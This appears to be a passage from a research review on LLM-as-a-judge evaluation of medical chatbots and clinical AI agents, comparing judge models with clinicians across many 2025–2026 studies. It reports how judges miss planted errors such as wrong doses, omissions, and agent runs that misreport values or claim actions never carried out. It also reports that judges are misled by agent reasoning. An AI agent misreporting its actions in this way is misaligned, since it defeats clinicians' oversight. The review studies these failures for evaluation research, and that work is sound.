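A source text can serve the same purpose as an expert's answer. If an AI summary of a patient's record leaves out warfarin, a judge model that has the record can find the omission by comparing the two. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford et al., 2025) tested this with 200 summaries, 160 for development and 40 for the final test. The judge models, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, scored the summaries with a nine-item instrument designed for clinicians. The best judge model had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the human raters, and using it as an extra or substitute rater did not significantly change the instrument's reliability.

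*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes an evaluator for a chatbot that answers real patients' questions about their operations. The judge model and the physicians sorted the exchanges into the same four categories and agreed in 93.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.852. The researchers attribute much of this agreement to the explicit framework.

The jury in *MedHELM* (2025), made up of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, rated responses to a more varied set of tasks. Its intraclass correlation with clinicians was only 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. Because MedHELM averages the models' ratings across its three criteria, a response that all three models rated 1 for accuracy and 5 for completeness and clarity would still average 3.7.

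An intraclass correlation depends on how much the responses differ in quality as well as on how well the raters agree, so the gap between 0.818 and 0.47 doesn't mean that Croxford and colleagues had a much better evaluator. For example, if the variance due to raters' errors is 0.5, the correlation is 0.8 when the variance between responses is 2, but 0.5 when the variance between responses is 0.5. Both studies used judge models that are now one or more generations old, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

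### When the checklist or the expert is wrong

A judge model can apply a checklist correctly and still misjudge an answer because the checklist itself is wrong. Before adapting HealthBench to Japan, Hisada and colleagues had an AI model translate it without other changes. One conversation, about chest pain, came from Brazil, and its checklist gave 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. None of the 54 chatbot answers earned those points, although 48 told the user to call 119, the right number in Japan. After physicians corrected the checklist, one answer's score rose from 0.51 to 0.84.

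The judge model had applied the translated criterion correctly. Physicians following the same criterion would also have marked it as not met, so an agreement study would have counted the judge model's verdicts as successes.

In conversations that needed no changes themselves, the judge model reversed 17.7% of its verdicts on criteria that physicians had reworded, compared with 7.3% when it regraded the same answers on unchanged criteria. The ranking of the 18 chatbots changed little (Kendall's tau of 0.82), so a developer who looked only at the ranking would have had little reason to suspect a problem with the checklist.

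More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control were already in HealthBench before translation. One criterion deducted 8 points for good first-aid advice, and one checklist both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication. In the Chinese test of laboratory reports, some criteria require an answer to name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, but the questions only ask for an interpretation. A chatbot could interpret the report correctly and still lose those points.

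Reference answers can be wrong too. In the South African study, the specialist panels disagreed with the hospital doctors' diagnosis in 137 of the 300 cases. That share is inflated because the researchers chose just over half of the cases on the basis that every AI model had scored badly against the hospital's diagnosis. Still, an evaluator that treated those diagnoses as correct would have marked down some correct chatbot answers.

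The jury's scores helped the researchers find the doubtful reference answers. The lower the jury scored the AI diagnoses for safety against the hospital's diagnosis, the more often the panel rejected the hospital's diagnosis. A low score can therefore be a reason to check the expert's answer as well as the chatbot's, though in this study specialists still had to decide which was right.

High agreement on a checklist or against an expert's diagnosis doesn't show whether a judge model could have supplied the standard itself. To test that, researchers could have the same judge model grade the same responses with and without the expert's help and compare both sets of verdicts with clinicians' own. A missing criterion is also harder to notice than a wrong one, because physicians and a judge model can agree perfectly on the criteria that are listed. Hisada and colleagues likewise note that their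 validation measured how faithfully the judge models applied the criteria, not whether they would catch errors the criteria didn't anticipate.

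## Studies in which the evaluator applied general rating scales

Agreement with clinicians was weaker in most studies that gave judge models only a general rating scale, and the results varied a lot by model and criterion.

### Eleven criteria in Rwanda

For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts, along with answers from five chatbots and local clinicians. To test judge models, Williams and colleagues used 524 of the questions, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Each question had up to six answers, which made about 3,000 answers to score from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria.

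The five judge models received the criteria, four examples of the doctors' scores, and an instruction to ignore length and phrasing. They had no Rwandan guidelines and no expert's answer, and they returned all eleven scores at once.

| | Criteria equivalent to doctors | Overall offset (odds ratio) | Effect of length (odds ratio) | Effect of own kind (odds ratio) | Change in Kinyarwanda (points) |
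|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 of 11 | Inconclusive (0.88) | 2.57 | – | +0.05 |
| MedGemma | 3 of 11 | Lenient | 1.11 | 0.79 | +0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 | Harsh (0.33) | 1.20 | 1.23 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 | Lenient (5.81) | 3.38 | 1.66 | +0.10 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 | Lenient | 1.98 | 1.05 | −0.13 |
| Doctors | – | – | 1.20 | 2.65 | – |

GPT-5's odds of giving a higher score were a third of the doctors', and it was harsh on eight criteria. Gemini's odds were nearly six times the doctors', and it was lenient on eight. (The paper's discussion credits GPT-5 with one equivalent criterion instead of two.)

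Combining models into juries helped only a little. The best jury gave Claude a weight of 0.45, Gemini 0.38 and MedGemma 0.16, and was equivalent to the doctors on five criteria, compared with one for a jury with equal weights. Williams and colleagues chose the weights using the same scores they then used to test the juries, so the best jury might do worse on new answers.

Even on the equivalent criteria, the judge models' scores matched the doctors' only on average. On individual answers, the average weighted kappa was 0.22 between a judge model and a doctor, 0.32 between two doctors, and 0.53 between two judge models. The doctors had an advantage in agreeing with each other because they had discussed their scores. The judge models agreed with one another much more than with the doctors, which suggests that they shared errors that averaging scores across a jury of models could not remove.

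All five judge models gave virtually every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the doctors saw bias in some of the answers. The models did not fail in this way on a related criterion, understanding of the local context.

The length column shows the factor by which the odds of a higher score rose with each standard deviation of extra length. Longer answers may be better, so the doctors' figure of 1.20 is a more useful baseline than 1. GPT-5 matched it, but Claude and Gemini favored long answers far more strongly, despite instructions not to. All the judge models except GPT-5 were also too lenient about irrelevant content, but they showed no such pattern for omissions.

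The doctors' preference for answers by other clinicians was the strongest own-group preference, with an odds ratio of 2.65. No such figure could be calculated for Claude because none of the answers came from a Claude model. The doctors may have preferred the clinicians' answers because they suited rural Rwanda better, rather than out of prejudice. Williams and colleagues also cite the original study of these answers as one in which models beat clinicians, so the odds ratio may mean only that the doctors rated human answers more generously than the judge models did.

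In Kinyarwanda, the scores from four of the five judge models moved further from the doctors' average scores. MedGemma's moved the most, by about a quarter of a point. GPT-OSS's scores moved closer, and the juries' scores hardly changed, partly because some models became harsher and others more lenient. Gemini's change was too uncertain to interpret.

### Infection control, eyes and joints

Leniency was the main problem in *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact* (Di Pumpo, Villani and colleagues, 2026). Chatbots wrote 101 health messages in English and Italian about preventing infections and antimicrobial resistance, in which germs stop responding to drugs. Three experts scored the messages from 1 to 5 on five criteria. ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored them too, which gave 404 sets of ratings including the experts'.

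The experts gave a 4 or 5 in 36% of their ratings, and the models did so in 58% to 63% of theirs. The experts gave the lowest score, 1 ("poor"), 59 times out of 505, while ChatGPT gave it seven times and Claude and Gemini never did. A hospital that reviewed only the messages these models scored 1 would therefore see almost none of those the experts considered poor.

The table shows each model's odds of giving a higher score, relative to the experts' odds.

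| Criterion | Claude | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of information | 10.2 | 2.4 | 12.4 |
| Quality of information | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 (not significant) |
| Persuasiveness | 45.5 | 67.4 | 0.8 (not significant) |
| Contribution to tackling resistance | 47.3 | 83.4 | 65.6 |
| Overall quality | 2.2 | 27.5 | 8.0 |

Di Pumpo and colleagues warn that the largest ratios are unreliable, because some scores hardly occurred. The direction of the differences is more informative. Two of the three models gave lower scores than the experts on quality of information, where the experts agreed with one another most, but all three gave much higher scores than the experts on the message's contribution to tackling resistance.

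Di Pumpo and colleagues suggest that judge models are lenient because their training rewards responses that please people. That can't fully explain how judge models rate, since GPT-5 gave harsh ratings in the Rwanda study. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* evaluated chatbots for rheumatology patients. When rating whether answers were ready to give to patients, the judge model gave far fewer top ratings than either of two rheumatologists, who agreed closely with each other. The judge model's agreement with physicians was substantial for safety, correctness and completeness but weak for adherence to guidelines.

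*An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* reports a small exploratory test on ten cases of childhood arthritis, scored from 1 to 3. The judge model was again more lenient than the human raters. Its averages were higher than the rheumatologists' by 0.1 points for factual consistency, 0.2 for safety, 0.4 for acknowledging the patient's input and 0.5 for the choice of treatment. Ten cases are too few to say whether the differences between criteria are real.

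Results were better in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, which tested a judge model on 640 answers to questions about eye problems. The model's kappa with a senior ophthalmologist was 0.79 for both accuracy and empathy, higher than the 0.66 and 0.65 between the ophthalmologist and a trainee. For completeness it was only 0.44, compared with 0.57 between the two doctors. This may be because accuracy concerns what the answer contains, whereas judging completeness requires identifying what is missing.

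### Finding incomplete answers

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University tested that ability directly in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, using answers to patients' questions from two sources. The first, MedExpert, has 540 answers to 108 questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had listed what each answer left out and how harmful the omission was. They considered 34% of the answers incomplete, meaning that an omission was more than mildly harmful. The other 1,281 answers came from HealthBench.

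They tried three designs:

- a three-point scale for whether an answer omits anything important
- a five-point scale based on the harm an omission could cause
- a case-specific checklist, scored by the share of items that the answer meets

Physicians wrote the checklists for HealthBench, but for MedExpert the judge models had to write their own. These models were Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM, a version of Llama with extra biomedical training. None of them was among the strongest models available in 2026.

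The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the evaluator scores a randomly chosen incomplete answer lower than a randomly chosen complete one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. Excluding the HealthBench checklists, the evaluators' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. The best result on MedExpert was 0.56. To catch 90% of incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read 90–92% of all the answers, so the evaluators would have saved them almost no work.

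### Why examples raised F1 but not discrimination

DeLucia and colleagues also tested the two rating scales with examples of graded answers. Most F1 scores for incomplete answers improved, some of them greatly. The table shows the results for GPT-5 Mini on HealthBench. The last row, calculated for this report, shows the results for an evaluator that calls every answer incomplete.

| | Recall | Precision | F1 | AUC |
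|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point scale | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Three-point scale with examples | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Five-point scale | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Five-point scale with examples | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Calls every answer incomplete | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

When given examples, the model called more answers incomplete. By the study's standard, 77% of the HealthBench answers were incomplete, so most of the extra flags were correct and F1 rose. But F1 would have risen further if the model had flagged every answer. The AUC fell slightly. It depends only on the order in which the evaluator ranks the answers, so it doesn't improve when a model merely becomes stricter.

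Llama's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63 on the three-point scale, so DeLucia and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe the AUC as flat in all cases. The rise probably occurred because Llama had previously passed nearly every answer and so had hardly ranked them. The versions with examples also told the model to search actively for missing information and to reason in four steps, so the examples may not explain all of the improvements or declines.

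The models' explanations suggest why they passed answers that clinicians considered incomplete. On the three-point scale without examples, the model had missed the omission entirely in 77% of these cases. Adding examples reduced that share to 50%, but the share in which the model identified the omission and treated it as minor rose by 27 percentage points. For the warfarin answer, that would mean pointing out that the chatbot had not mentioned the drug interaction but passing the answer anyway.

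### The same verdict for different reasons

When an evaluator and the clinicians both rated an answer incomplete, the evaluator identified all or nearly all of the clinicians' concerns in 24.6% of cases, some in 45.2%, and none in 30.2%. One answer was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the evaluator's comment called for a list of symptoms that mean a woman should stop and seek care. A developer who used the evaluator's comments to improve the chatbot would have left out the clinician's warning.

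The study doesn't show how often two clinicians would name different omissions, so these figures have no human baseline. GPT-5 Mini, one of the judge models under test, also did the comparing, after the researchers gave it a few examples they had labeled by hand.

A more serious weakness is that the "clinician" verdicts in the HealthBench half of the study came partly from a model. Physicians wrote the checklists, but GPT-4.1 decided which items each answer met, and the researchers counted an answer as complete if it met at least 75% of them. More than three-quarters of the answers failed, although they were the "ideal" ones supplied with HealthBench. An evaluator could therefore lose marks for passing a good answer that lacked a few minor points. The MedExpert results are more trustworthy because clinicians listed the omissions themselves, and the judge models did worse there.

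### Questions from surgical patients

The surgical evaluator in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* did much better. At two Mayo Clinic sites, 112 patients had 1,285 exchanges with a chatbot about their operations. Two physicians classified each exchange, with a third available to settle disagreements, and considered 357 responses (28%) incorrect. The judge model flagged 372 responses, including 322 of the incorrect ones, a recall of 90%. Physicians could have found those 322 by reading only the flagged exchanges, 29% of the total. On MedExpert, where the share of bad answers was similar, the same recall would have required reading about 90% of the answers.

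The evaluator agreed closely with the physicians in all four categories. For questions within the chatbot's scope, it matched them on 94% of good answers and 91% of poor ones. For questions outside that scope, such as those about insurance, it matched them on 42 of the 44 that the chatbot handled properly and 28 of the 33 that the chatbot handled improperly.

The evaluator failed 50 in-scope answers that the physicians had accepted, half of them for not being specific enough and another ten for including a generic instruction to call the emergency services. The chatbot and the evaluator both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the evaluator could have missed the model's own errors. The recall of 90% shows that this problem was limited, at least for errors that the physicians recognized.

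This evaluator used a decision tree rather than a general rating scale. It first checked whether the question was within the chatbot's remit, then whether the response was adequate. It also had approved guidelines and patient education material. Before the test, the developers refined its instructions on 132 invented questions, then made no further changes.

### What the judge model had to work from

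The surgical evaluator and HealthBench's judge model came close to physicians' verdicts, but the best judge model in Rwanda was equivalent to physicians on only four of eleven criteria. The best-supported explanation for this difference is the information available to the judge model. In Rwanda, it had criteria and examples but no list of the facts a particular answer needed.

The Johns Hopkins study provides the most direct comparison, because the same judge models graded the same HealthBench answers with and without the physicians' checklists. The AUC was 0.85–0.93 with the checklists and 0.50–0.66 without them. DeLucia and colleagues point out that the comparison is partly circular, because GPT-4.1 had used those checklists to produce the standard against which the judges were measured. The results show that judge models can apply a checklist much as GPT-4.1 does but can't infer its contents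 without seeing it, which a physician might not be able to do either.

Evidence from outside medicine supports the same conclusion. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three judge models graded essays from Thai law exams. Agreement among them fell from 0.77 to 0.57 when the researchers withheld the grading rules, and to 0.47 when they withheld the reference answer instead. But these figures measure agreement among models, which can rise without any gain in accuracy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the criteria increased judge models' agreement with one another but not with people.

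A reference answer doesn't solve everything. The South African jury had the specialists' own diagnosis and still scored safety almost a point too low.

### Yes-or-no verdicts or five steps

Williams and colleagues also suggest that the rating format affects agreement, since HealthBench uses yes-or-no verdicts and they used a five-point scale. If a doctor gives an answer a 4 and a judge model gives it a 5, they disagree on the scale but would probably both give a yes. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reported agreement of 0.82–0.93 for structured tasks with yes-or-no criteria and 0.64–0.79 for summaries and reports with broader scales. But the tasks differed as well as the formats, so the review can't separate their effects.

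The yes-or-no format alone did not help the Johns Hopkins evaluators. When the judge models wrote their own yes-or-no checklists for MedExpert, the AUC was 0.50 or 0.51, no better than with the rating scales. This result is the best evidence for separating the effect of the format from that of the physicians' knowledge, because these checklists lacked that knowledge.

Offsets also occur with yes-or-no verdicts. In *MAM-AI*, a study of a chatbot for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, Ren (2026) compared five judge models with physicians on 6,853 HealthBench verdicts. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and GPT-5's share was nearly 19 percentage points lower. The odds ratio was about 0.4, close to the 0.33 in Rwanda, so GPT-5 was harsher than the human raters in both formats.

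Ren's results also show that the ranking of evaluators depends on the measure. Where the physicians agreed with each other, Llama 4 Maverick matched them 88.7% of the time and GPT-5 71.8%, but marking every criterion as met would have produced 85.2% agreement. Of the criteria that physicians marked as not met, Llama identified 44.6% and GPT-5 81.9%.

The studies conflict partly because they used different tests of equivalence. OpenAI compared its judge model's agreement with physicians to the physicians' agreement with one another. Williams and colleagues required average scores within 0.2 points of the doctors'. GPT-5 could not have passed a comparable test on Ren's data. The different tests don't fully explain the conflict, though, because the judge models in Rwanda also agreed with doctors less than the doctors agreed with one another.

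The number of steps on a rating scale may itself affect how closely models agree with people. On tasks outside medicine, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the closest agreement on a scale from 0 to 5 and the weakest on a scale from 0 to 10, so a scale with about five steps is not a bad choice in itself.

### Criteria together or separately

Results tend to look more favorable when a study combines criteria, because opposite errors cancel out, as some of Claude's did in Rwanda. In the infection-control study, an overall figure would have hidden that two models rated the quality of information harshly. But OpenAI also reported results for each of HealthBench's 34 general criteria, so combining criteria can't explain why its judge model did well.

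Another possibility is that scoring many criteria at once, as the models did in Rwanda, makes them grade worse. A clear, friendly answer might then get a high safety score too. *Agreement Without Alignment* reports that grading each criterion separately tends to help, based on experiments on essays and on following instructions. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), which ran those experiments, also found that the effects of changing the criteria depended on the subject and the judge model.

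People, like judge models, let their view of one quality affect how they score another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that when judge models and two human raters used the same scoring instrument, no model showed this effect more strongly than the more affected human. Grading one criterion at a time does not guarantee accuracy either. The judge model for second opinions that Bokov and colleagues tested graded each criterion separately, with a description of each score, but its safety scores were still off by about one point on a four-step scale.

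None of the health studies compared the two approaches on the same answers. The surgical evaluator made all its decisions in a single pass and did well, so grading everything together can still produce good agreement when the task is narrow and the model has guidelines.

### Local knowledge

Local doctors know which drugs a clinic stocks, how far away the hospital is and how patients will understand a piece of advice. Williams and colleagues think this local knowledge was the main difference between the doctors and the judge models. The results in Kinyarwanda and the judge models' failure to notice demographic bias both fit that view.

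A study in Kenya makes the finding about bias harder to interpret. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), six Kenyan family physicians scored answers to 507 cases on almost the same eleven criteria. Average scores for avoiding demographic bias were between 4.86 and 4.94 out of 5, even though the study used the lower score whenever two physicians differed by a point. A judge model that gave every answer a 5 would have been within 0.2 points of the physicians' averages and so would have met the Rwandan limits.

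The Kenyan physicians may have seen less bias because the answers contained less, or they may have applied the criterion differently. The study by Mwaniki and colleagues shows that local knowledge doesn't always lead doctors to see bias where a model reports none. It doesn't show that the models in Rwanda were right, because it did not test judge models.

A lack of local knowledge also can't explain the poor results elsewhere. The messages about infection control were in English and Italian, and the judge models were still lenient. MedExpert's questions about pregnancy and mental health did not depend on conditions in a Rwandan clinic, yet the evaluators barely beat chance. Williams and colleagues have published the answers and the doctors' scores. Other researchers could therefore test how much local knowledge matters in Rwanda by having the same judge models grade the answers again with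 Rwandan guidelines.

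## Planted-error experiments: do evaluators catch answers that read well but are wrong?

In a planted-error test, researchers take a correct answer, change one clinically important fact, leave the rest of the wording alone, and have the evaluator score both versions. If the evaluator detects the error and gives it enough weight, the altered version should score lower.

Clinicians only have to decide whether the planted error could matter to a patient, not agree on how good the answer is overall. One doctor might give the original a 5 and another a 3, but both should score the altered version lower. The two versions have nearly the same length, tone and layout, so these can't explain much of a difference in score.

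Scores also vary a little from run to run, so some will fall by chance and others will rise. Subtracting the rises from the falls allows for this:

net detection = share of pairs in which the altered version does worse − share in which it does better

An evaluator that fails every answer has perfect recall, but its net detection is zero because it fails the sound versions too.

A planted-error test can't measure how often chatbots make such mistakes, because the researchers decide how many errors to plant. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones chatbots make on their own.

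### A wrong dose that no criterion mentions

Suppose a chatbot gives the woman on warfarin a good answer. The answer warns her that ibuprofen could cause serious bleeding, suggests 500 mg of acetaminophen up to four times a day instead, gives sound advice about rest and ice, and is easy to follow. It earns 10 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 20 points out of 20 on the five-item checklist for her question.

If the dose in the answer were changed from 500 mg to 2,000 mg, she could take 8,000 mg a day, twice the usual maximum for adults, and badly damage her liver. The answer would still keep all 20 points, because it warns about bleeding, suggests a safer type of painkiller, and doesn't recommend ibuprofen. The judge model may well be able to recognize that the dose is dangerous, but no criterion covers it.

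A sixth criterion, worth 5 points for a safe dose, would lower the score to 20 ÷ 25, or 80%, if the judge model detected the mistake. But the physician would have had to think of doses before seeing the answer, and the next chatbot might get something else wrong, such as how long she can safely wait before seeing a doctor.

### Thirteen types of error

In September 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford tested how often evaluators catch answers that read well but are wrong. For *When Rubrics Fail*, they had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, a test based on clinical cases posted online. They also compiled a list of 13 types of error from published research on medical chatbots and revised it with a panel of clinicians.

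Two models selected the types of error that could apply to each answer (a dose error, for example, requires an answer that mentions a dose). A third model then planted the error. A program checked that the edit stayed within set limits, and a fourth model checked that the intended error was present, could affect the patient's care, and did not make the answer read badly. If an edit failed, the third model tried once more. This produced 6,344 pairs of answers.

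Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and a pharmacist, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of reviews, they thought the planted error could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Both reviewers caught an error that replaced acetaminophen and ibuprofen with aspirin in an answer about a child's ear infection. Aspirin can cause a rare but dangerous illness called Reye's syndrome in children. The reviewers were unanimous about wrong doses, wrong thresholds and advice to wait when care is urgent, but they often disagreed about invented evidence. When an answer supported a true statistic about hair transplants with a made-up registry study, a doctor thought the study might sway the patient's decision, but a physiotherapist did not.

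The benchmarks' own checklists missed most of the errors:

| | Score fell | No change | Score rose | Net detection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31% | 58% | 11% | 20 |
| LiveMedBench | 16% | 77% | 7% | 9 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7% | 89% | 4% | 3 |

The researchers counted how often scores fell, not how far. HealthBench Professional probably did worst because it has only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench.

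The next table shows the HealthBench results by type of error. The last column gives the share of altered answers for which none of the question's own criteria covered the altered content, according to a majority of three models. The table leaves out a thirteenth type, failing to ask for needed information, because it had only six pairs.

| Planted error | Score fell | No change | Score rose | No relevant criterion |
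|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when care is urgent | 73% | 24% | 4% | 24% |
| Treatment that contradicts the evidence | 61% | 34% | 6% | 45% |
| Treatment that is unsafe for this patient | 57% | 39% | 5% | 47% |
| Emergency advice for a minor problem | 47% | 42% | 12% | 47% |
| Missing step or warning | 34% | 56% | 11% | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31% | 56% | 13% | 41% |
| Research finding applied too broadly | 20% | 70% | 10% | 64% |
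| Wrong dose | 20% | 69% | 12% | 72% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 19% | 67% | 14% | 80% |
| Invented study, statistic or guideline | 19% | 66% | 16% | 95% |
| Unjustified certainty | 18% | 73% | 10% | 79% |
| Wrong threshold for acting | 16% | 72% | 12% | 88% |

The clinicians were as worried by wrong doses and thresholds as by advice to delay urgent care, but wrong numbers rarely lowered the scores. A physician writing a checklist for a question about chest pain will naturally include when to call an ambulance, but can't list every number a chatbot might get wrong.

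Gaps in the checklists only partly explain the missed errors. For most answers with a missing step or a wrong diagnosis, the checklist included a relevant criterion, but the score usually stayed the same. Across all types of error, the relevant criteria had a net detection of only about 22 points. Some of these criteria were probably too loose. The researchers counted a criterion as relevant to a dose error if it referred to the drug, but an answer can meet "recommends acetaminophen" while giving a dangerous dose.

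Longer checklists didn't solve the problem either. They produced fewer ties, but partly because each extra criterion adds another verdict that can change at random. Among HealthBench questions with the fewest criteria, 88% of score changes were in the right direction, compared with 68% among those with the most.

A better judge model helped somewhat. On a separate set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs, net detection was 22 points with GPT-4.1, 24 with GLM 5.2 and 31 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even with Gemini, the score stayed the same or rose in 60% of pairs.

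Errors were also harder to catch in answers from better chatbots. Scores fell in 47% of pairs when the original answers came from OpenBioLLM, a weak medical model, but in only 31% when they came from o3. Answers from o3 were more than twice as long, and the researchers estimate that length accounts for roughly 35–43% of the differences between chatbots. As chatbots improve, their remaining mistakes may become harder for evaluators to find.

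### Errors in patient records

Judge models did much better in a study where they could check the facts. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in the work of AI agents rather than in chatbot answers. The agents looked up test results and placed orders in a simulated electronic health record. One task, for example, was to check a patient's potassium level and order a supplement if it was low.

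Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs, including 56 scripted ones, and made 416 faulty copies with one error each. Six judge models, all free to download, then classified each run as containing an error or not. The table shows how many errors they detected when given the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data from the record. It also shows the results for a program that applied fixed rules.

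| Planted error | Average judge model | Majority of six judges | Rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Decision that ignores a lab result | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Skipped lab check | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Reported value that contradicts the record | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| Action reported but never carried out | 80% | 90% | 100% |
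| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| All errors | 84% | 87% | 71% |

The judge models wrongly flagged only 6% of the correct runs. Their net detection was 75 points, far above the 20 for HealthBench's checklists. It is slightly less than 84 − 6 because correct runs with several faulty copies count more than once. The comparison with HealthBench isn't quite fair, because many of these errors were cruder (the planted doses were wrong by a factor of ten) and the judge models were asked directly whether something was wrong.

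When the judge models saw only the agent's final message, they flagged more than half of the correct runs, and their net detection was about zero. Many of the errors couldn't be detected from that message alone. For example, an agent that skips a potassium test can end with the same message as one that orders it. Showing the judges the agent's actions helped, and adding data from the patient's record raised net detection by another 39 points and cut false alarms from 39% to 7%.

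Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall result, and it lowered net detection of misreported values by 18 points, plausibly because the judge models relied on the agent's account of a test result instead of comparing it with the record.

These detection rates don't apply to chatbots, which often have no record to check against, but chatbot evaluators probably still need evidence. If the woman's warfarin appears in her medical record but not in her question, an evaluator that is given only the conversation can't detect that ibuprofen is dangerous for her.

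Errors are much rarer in practice than in the experiment, so the rates also don't show how useful the warnings would be in real use. Ghafouri calculates that 25% of the best judge model's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs contained an error, and 63% if 5% did.

### Answers that experts had already failed

Researchers can also test evaluators on errors that chatbots made on their own, rather than planted ones. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) had clinicians grade answers to 40 rare diagnostic cases, each presented in five versions with progressively fewer clues. In the version with the fewest clues, the average score for diagnostic precision fell to 0.45 out of 1, but GPT-4o mini's answers were still clear and well organized, scoring 0.88 for communication.

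The researchers then collected 142 answers that the experts had scored 0.25 or less. Four judge models received the full case, the scoring rules and the correct diagnosis, and graded these answers. A score of 0.75 or more counted as a pass.

| Judge model | Failed answers with a valid score | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | 138 | 138 (100%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 142 | 126 (89%) |
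| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 141 | 80 (57%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 142 | 68 (48%) |

In one case, the chatbot's reasoning included signs of pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage farther along. The experts gave the diagnosis no credit, but the judge models gave it full marks. The judge models received the reasoning as well as the answer, and the reasoning may have misled them, much as the agents' reasoning seems to have done in the study of patient records.

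These results are weak evidence about current evaluators, because three of the judge models are very small and GPT-4o mini dates from 2024. A low score on any one of seven qualities could put an answer among the 142, so some of those answers may have had the right diagnosis. Most importantly, Ajmal M. and colleagues did not report how many good answers the same judges passed. HuatuoGPT-o1 may pass every answer, in which case its 100% doesn't show that it is especially likely to miss errors in fluent answers.

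### Why judge models miss errors

Newer judge models can make similar mistakes. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice exam questions into open ones and gave the judge models the official answers. A physician then studied 71 cases in which one medical expert had disagreed with all seven judge models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

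In 14 of these cases, the answer contained the expected content but also included extra material with a significant mistake. The experts rejected all 14, but the judge models accepted them. In another 20, the answer addressed a different but reasonable reading of the question. The experts accepted 19 of those, while the judge models rejected them for not matching the official answer. In both groups, the judge models seem to have checked for the expected content and given too little weight to the rest of the answer.

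The judge models also read medical terms superficially. Fourteen answers, some of them also in the first group, contained terms that don't exist, such as hybrids of Polish and Latin. The experts rejected 12 of these answers, all of which the judge models accepted. The study can't show how common any of these mistakes are, because Lasik and colleagues chose cases that involved disagreements.

If judge models check for what is present, that would also explain why they are poor at detecting what is missing, as in the Johns Hopkins study. Ghafouri cites similar work by Fox and colleagues, in which judge models detected added or altered content in AI-written clinical notes but were close to chance at detecting omissions.

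Another possible cause is that a judge model shares the blind spots of the chatbot it grades, a risk that Li and colleagues raise in their review. A smaller experiment in *When Rubrics Fail* provides some evidence that models tend to miss the same errors. It used 490 pairs of correct and incorrect answers from a dataset called MedHallu, whose creators had labeled each error easy, medium or hard according to how many of three strong models failed to detect it. With general criteria such as "medically accurate", GPT-4.1's net detection was 87 points on the easy errors but only 28 on the hard ones. A smaller judge model, Qwen3-14B, did worse than chance on the hard errors, scoring the incorrect answer higher in 47% of pairs and the correct one in 26%.

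A judge model sometimes passes an answer even though its own explanation identifies the error. Ghafouri reviewed 40 cases in which a judge model had passed a run with a misreported value. In nine of them, the explanation acknowledged that the value contradicted the record.

Evaluators did much better in other tests. The judge models that Diekmann and colleagues tested caught almost all of the answers that contradicted the medical consensus. An experiment by Sharma, cited in *When Rubrics Fail*, found that HealthBench scores changed substantially when the meaning of sentences in an answer was reversed. The results probably differ because of how much of the answer is wrong. Reversing the main advice is likely to contradict a criterion or information the judge model has learned well, whereas changing one number in a long answer may not contradict either.

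### Remedies

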